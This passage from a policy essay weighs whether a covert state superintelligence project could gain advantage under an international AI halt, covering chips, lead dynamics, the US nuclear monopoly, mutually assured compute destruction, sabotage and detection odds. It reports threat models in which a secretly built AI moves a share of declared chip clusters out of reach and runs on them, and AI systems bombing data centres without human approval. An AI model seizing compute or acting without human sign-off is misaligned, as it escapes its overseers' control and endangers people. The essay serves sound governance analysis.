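4. Use the result, or threaten to use it, against states that can retaliate.

Cyber power requires the fewest of these steps because it needs no factory. Copies of the model can search for weaknesses in software and write the code to exploit them. But defenders can repair a weakness once they know about it, and declared developers could use permitted models to look for the same weaknesses. A cyberattack could also do enormous damage without giving the attacker lasting control over anyone.

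Most military power takes longer to build. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it unlikely that states could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, so a new drone design is worth little until a factory has made many thousands of them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that many states rely on Chinese manufacturers for key drone and robot parts. A Chinese covert project would therefore have an advantage at the third step, while a project elsewhere might have to buy parts from the country it hoped to overtake.

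Nuclear weapons make the fourth step much harder. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it improved military capability extremely quickly, before anybody intervened, and undermined other states' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. A few surviving missile submarines could destroy an attacker's cities. The project would need to find every submarine, stop the missiles or block the order to fire, and its leaders would have to trust a system they had never tried in a war.

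Economic power is the hardest kind to gain in secret. A state would have to give thousands of firms access to the model to make its whole economy more productive, and rivals would notice. MIRI also asks whether a project could gain a decisive advantage through propaganda and persuasion. This would require no factories, but the project would still have to reach the people it wanted to persuade.

### The chips to run the model

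A better model is of little use to a covert project without chips to run it. A small hidden stock of chips is a bigger handicap for running models than for training them, because more efficient training methods don't necessarily reduce the computing power needed to run a model. If each copy needs the same computing power, a project with a 200th of the open side's total can run about a 200th as many copies.

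Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang similarly treat a state's power from AI as the capability of its models multiplied by the number of chips available to run them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect chips to matter more in future. Until recently, trying ten thousand solutions to a difficult scientific problem was almost always too expensive. If AI makes such searches cheap enough for states with plenty of computing power, strategic advantage may depend more on chips and the energy to run them than on scarce experts.

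The table assumes that each side uses all its listed chips to run copies. The first three rows compare a project's 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents with the half of the world's chips that Plan A's planners assign to AI research at the start of 2029. The fourth row allows for the hundredfold growth in computing power that Plan A forecasts by 2033. The number of declared chips in the last row is hypothetical.

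| Situation | Open side's chips | Hidden chips | Open copies per covert copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cost per copy | 100 million | 500,000 | 200 |
| Covert model costs five times as much to run | 100 million | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| Covert model costs a tenth as much to run | 100 million | 500,000 | 20 |
| Equal cost, after hundredfold growth | 10 billion | 500,000 | 20,000 |
| Chip industry dismantled | 50,000 | 100,000 | 0.5 |

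The last row illustrates Daniel Kokotajlo's point, in the AI Futures Project's discussion, that 100,000 hidden chips would give a covert project little strategic advantage under Plan A but might give it a real one if governments had dismantled the chip industry. The project's model could be equally good in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how many chips others have.

Whether more copies can make up for a weaker model depends on the task. Two hundred copies of a weaker model may well outperform one copy of a better model at checking software for flaws or controlling drones, because such work divides easily into parts. They may be no help with a scientific problem that none of them can solve. A covert project would therefore do best if it used its few copies on a small number of very hard problems and had other ways to carry out the solutions. It would also have to decide how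 many chips to divert from training its next model to running copies of the current one.

A covert project could also try to seize some of the open world's chips. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion suggests that a secretly built, smarter AI could devise a plan to move a few percent of the declared clusters to places that other states couldn't easily bomb, and then run on them. Three percent of 200 million chips would be 6 million, or twelve times a hidden stock of 500,000. Under Plan A, the AI could also try to use robots and drones that the open economy had already built. In a world without a modern chip industry, it would first have to build all of this itself, and the participant expects others to notice the construction and bomb it. This is a good objection to counting only hidden chips, and it makes the security of declared data centres part of the defence against a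 covert project.

### Leads that grow and leads that fade

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion, because months could separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones.

The argument works if advances in AI speed up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one six months behind the other, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. The table compares steady progress with the case in which each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

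| Leader's time since AI took over research | Leader's efficiency advantage with steady doublings | Leader's efficiency advantage with faster doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 years | 1.4 times | 2.5 times |
| 4 years | 1.4 times | 33 times |

If doublings come at a steady pace, the six-month lead never becomes more valuable, but if each comes faster than the last, the lead is worth little for three years and a great deal in the fourth. An intelligence service that measured the gap early could then dismiss a lead that was about to become dangerous. But this acceleration assumes that nothing else slows the leader, and a covert project would soon need more chips for experiments.

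Other scholars expect leads to matter much less because people take a long time to put new technology to use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, since organisations have to change how they work to get much out of it. Armies have the same problem. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give the example of the tank, which Britain introduced in the First World War and Germany used much more systematically in the Second.

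Slow diffusion should hold back a covert project more than an open one. Generals can't train thousands of soldiers to use a secret system, and firms can't reorganise around it. But the project might find uses that don't require large organisations, such as cyberattacks or further AI research. Very capable AI might also do much of the reorganising itself. Past technologies such as steam engines and computers are a poor guide here because they couldn't help plan their own adoption.

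Leads in AI have also been short. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. That gap may have shrunk partly because both models were approaching the maximum score, which left little room for a difference. Anybody can also use and study these companies' products. Rivals might take much longer to copy a covert project that published nothing, because they wouldn't know what it had achieved.

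Rivals might steal a covert project's work. *Against racing to AGI* cites research which found that companies can't prevent states from stealing models at current levels of cybersecurity. A covert project would guard its model more carefully than a company does, but a rival intelligence service that got in could still erase almost all of the project's lead in one operation.

These arguments all concern what one state can do to another, but a state may also lose control of its own AI. MIRI considers this the default outcome if superintelligence is built in the near future. It warns that advanced AI will probably have its own goals, so a state may be unable to use it for strategic advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns policymakers of loss of control, war between the competitors, and a rival's victory. If the project's own government can't control the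 model, the size of its lead over other governments hardly matters. A project that has fallen behind could also be the first to lose control, because it has more reason to take risks and no outside experts to check its precautions.

### What the nuclear monopoly achieved

The American nuclear monopoly is a useful test because it gave one state a clear lead for four years in a technology that looked decisive. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. In its work on AI and international security, OpenAI describes the early Cold War as perhaps the closest historical parallel to the present. It notes that states took decades to adapt to the new weapons and came close to disaster in the process.

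The atomic monopoly gave the United States little control over Soviet behaviour. Between 1945 and 1949, Moscow helped bring communist governments to power across eastern Europe. In June 1948, it blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs. The Western allies supplied the city by airlift, and the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949, before it had a bomb of its own. The monopoly may have helped deter a Soviet attack on western Europe, but historians can't know whether Stalin would otherwise have ordered one.

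One reason was that the United States was slow to turn its invention into a force. According to figures it later declassified, it had 9 atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Soviet armies in central Europe could have advanced westward while the United States was still using up this stockpile. A lead can also expire because its holder doesn't want to use it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a preventive strike on the Soviet Union, but American leaders were unwilling to start another war and never carried one out.

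The United States also misjudged how long its lead would last. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Spies had given Moscow details of the American design, and the Soviet bomb closely copied it. A government that runs a covert AI project could similarly misjudge how quickly its rivals will catch up.

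In several ways, the United States in 1945 was better placed than a covert AI project would be. It had the world's largest economy and had shown everyone what its weapon could do. A covert project would have a small share of the world's chips and couldn't make an open threat without revealing itself. If the United States gained so little from four years as the only country with the bomb, a modest and secret AI lead probably wouldn't let a state dictate to its rivals.

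The comparison with the US nuclear monopoly, like the one with biological weapons, fails for an AI that can improve itself. A superintelligence might also help with all the steps that took the United States years, including production and defence against retaliation. The monopoly is therefore good evidence of how much a lead would matter if the project had a somewhat better model, but weak evidence if it had an extremely capable one that it could run in large numbers.

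### Resuming development with idle chips

If a covert project took the lead, the restrained states could resume their own development. Suppose they needed a model one year beyond the pre-deal frontier, measured at the pre-deal pace of progress. Training it with pre-deal methods would take about 7.5 × 10²⁸ operations, which a quarter of their 100 million research chips could complete in about three months. A covert project with 500,000 chips might have spent twelve years reaching the same point.

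In practice, the response would take longer than three months. Berg and Ho estimated in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025) that the American government could bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year just by combining companies' chips in one project. They warn that developers also need time for experiments and smaller trial runs before a very large one. After a long halt, the staff might be out of practice too. But these delays would probably last months, and the prospect of such a response should make cheating less attractive. A government would have little reason to invest in a covert project for a decade if its rivals could match the result within a year, unless it expected to make use of its lead before then or to avoid detection altogether.

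Participants in the AI Futures Project's discussion disagree about whether either superpower would want to cheat. One thinks that governments frightened enough to sign a strong deal would also be frightened of building the AI in secret. Another replies that each government could still gain power by building an AI more capable than is best for the world. In this participant's view, more frightened governments would agree on a lower limit and have the same incentive to exceed it. The first participant answers that countries sometimes keep their promises even when cheating would benefit them.

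The idle chips that deter a covert project also make a broken deal more dangerous, which is Tom Davidson's main criticism of Plan A. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he calculates that the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040 while the deal held software back. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power speeds up an intelligence explosion about five times. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal could then take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (roughly 600 times faster).

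The largest of these figures depends on one estimate holding across a ten-thousandfold increase in computing power. If research speed instead rose with the cube root of computing power, as it does when experiments have a weight of one third, the increase would make research about 22 times faster, not 600. A year's progress would still take only about 17 days. Davidson's concern therefore doesn't depend on the exact rate, though the slower rate would give officials time to meet before the race ended, and the faster one would not.

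Published algorithms that go unused add to the danger. Under Plan A, a joint body decides which ones are too dangerous to use, and anyone who broke the deal could apply all the forbidden ones at once. Davidson also expects the number of states and companies capable of a very fast intelligence explosion to grow through the 2030s. If each feared that another was about to start, each would have a reason to go first.

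Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese forces, and the chips there would work only while China kept sending them messages to continue. China would put its own data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either government caught the other breaking the deal, it could destroy the other's computing power.

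Davidson doubts that the arrangement would work. A government might take days to detect a violation, and the intelligence explosion could be over by then. The violator could also copy its model elsewhere before losing its data centres, and it might already have disabled the shutdown mechanism or sent troops to defend the sites.

Davidson worries most about whether the other government would carry out its threat. If it did, it would lose its own data centres in return, its citizens would suffer enormously, and it might be in a weaker position in any race that followed. He estimates that China would have about half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but only about a tenth as much if both were reduced to the chips they had kept in storage. Beijing would therefore carry out the threat only if it feared an uncontrolled superintelligence more than losing the race. To remove this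 hesitation, he suggests that highly reliable AI systems might bomb data centres without waiting for human approval, but a system that misread the evidence could then launch an unjustified attack.

Davidson leans towards the opposite design, in which governments would cap chips and let software improve slowly. They could add chips later if needed, whereas owners would strongly resist destroying existing ones. To limit leaks to covert projects, he suggests that declared developers favour methods that work only at large scale, and that they fit their software closely to their own chips so that it runs badly on hidden ones.

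This design would leave fewer resources for a sudden race, but the declared states would also respond more slowly to a covert project and have fewer AI copies to run against it. A government that mainly fears a secret rival has reason to keep a large reserve of chips, while one that mainly fears an intelligence explosion has reason to keep a small one, even though this would make a covert project of a given size relatively stronger.

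### Threatening sabotage

States could also try to stop a covert project instead of racing it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each state expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate through AI. The measures could escalate from spying and covert sabotage to cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on data centres. A government that expects such an attempt to fail has less reason to make it.

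Sabotage can work even if the attacker has no good AI, so it would still be possible without a chip industry. It can also be much faster than catching up. A successful attack on the power supply or cooling of one large site could stop most of a covert project's work immediately, although the project might keep copies of its model elsewhere.

The threat of sabotage works best against visible projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that a system based on this threat stays stable only if states can clearly observe each other's projects and interfere with them. Security must keep models away from terrorists while still allowing foreign governments to observe and sabotage the work. A covert project is designed to avoid being seen, and states can't attack a site they can't locate. Even if they find it, attacking a nuclear-armed state could start a war. MIRI rates the risk of war as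 high in a world that relies on threats of sabotage.

These threats might also give a government a reason to hide its project more carefully, or to speed it up once it suspected that others had found it. Sabotage is therefore useful alongside detection but can't replace it.

### How long a project could stay hidden

Time works against a secret because investigators get repeated chances to find it. If they have the same independent chance *p* of discovering a project each year, the project remains hidden after *t* years with probability:

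(1 − *p*)ᵗ

A project with a 10% chance of being discovered each year has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of staying hidden for ten years. If the yearly chance of discovery is 30%, the chance of staying hidden that long falls to 3%.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Still hidden after 5 years | After 10 years | After 12 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| 30% | 17% | 3% | 1% | less than 0.1% |

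A project that needs twelve years to reach a dangerous capability therefore has about a 28% chance of getting there undetected at the lower rate, and about 1% at the higher one. If it needs only five years, the chances rise to 59% and 17%. Anything that slows the project also gives investigators more time to find it, so a chip shortage helps the deal by more than its effect on research alone. By the same formula, a 70% chance of discovery over twelve years corresponds to a yearly chance of a little under 10%.

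Investigators could use chip records to estimate the maximum size of a hidden project. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that investigators can trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them and could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Electricity use could also help reveal large sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so 500,000 would need about 650 megawatts. According to a 2023 estimate, only about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts. Spies, intercepted communications, interviews and whistleblowers could provide evidence that satellites and power records miss.

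Even so, *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that investigators couldn't completely rule out a hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be hard to hide. Nobody has measured the yearly chance of discovering such a site, so the 10% and 30% figures are illustrative.

The assumption that each year is independent is also doubtful, mainly because projects differ in how well they hide. Suppose half of them face a 2% yearly chance of discovery and half face 18%. The average is 10% in the first year, but after ten years 48% of the projects are still hidden, compared with 35% if every project had faced a 10% chance each year. Most of the projects still hidden are the ones that hide well, so the average chance of finding one in the following year has fallen to about 4%. Ten years without a discovery would make it less likely that a project existed, but any that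 did exist would probably be hard to find. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which kept its full size hidden for well over a decade, fits this pattern.

The yearly chance of detection could change for other reasons. It may be highest at the start, when the project has to gather its chips and staff, and rise again when it begins to build weapons or use its model against other states. Better monitoring or a single defector could expose a project that had escaped notice for years. A change of government might weaken inspections in many places at once, or lead insiders to talk. Such events make the chances in different years depend on one another, so multiplying a fixed yearly chance can give an answer that is much too precise and either too high or too low.

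Governments may also take years to act after the first signs of a covert project appear. Investigators may find a suspicious power line years before they can prove what it serves, and a government may dismiss their evidence because acting on it would wreck the deal. If officials wait two years for proof, the project has two more years to turn its lead into power.
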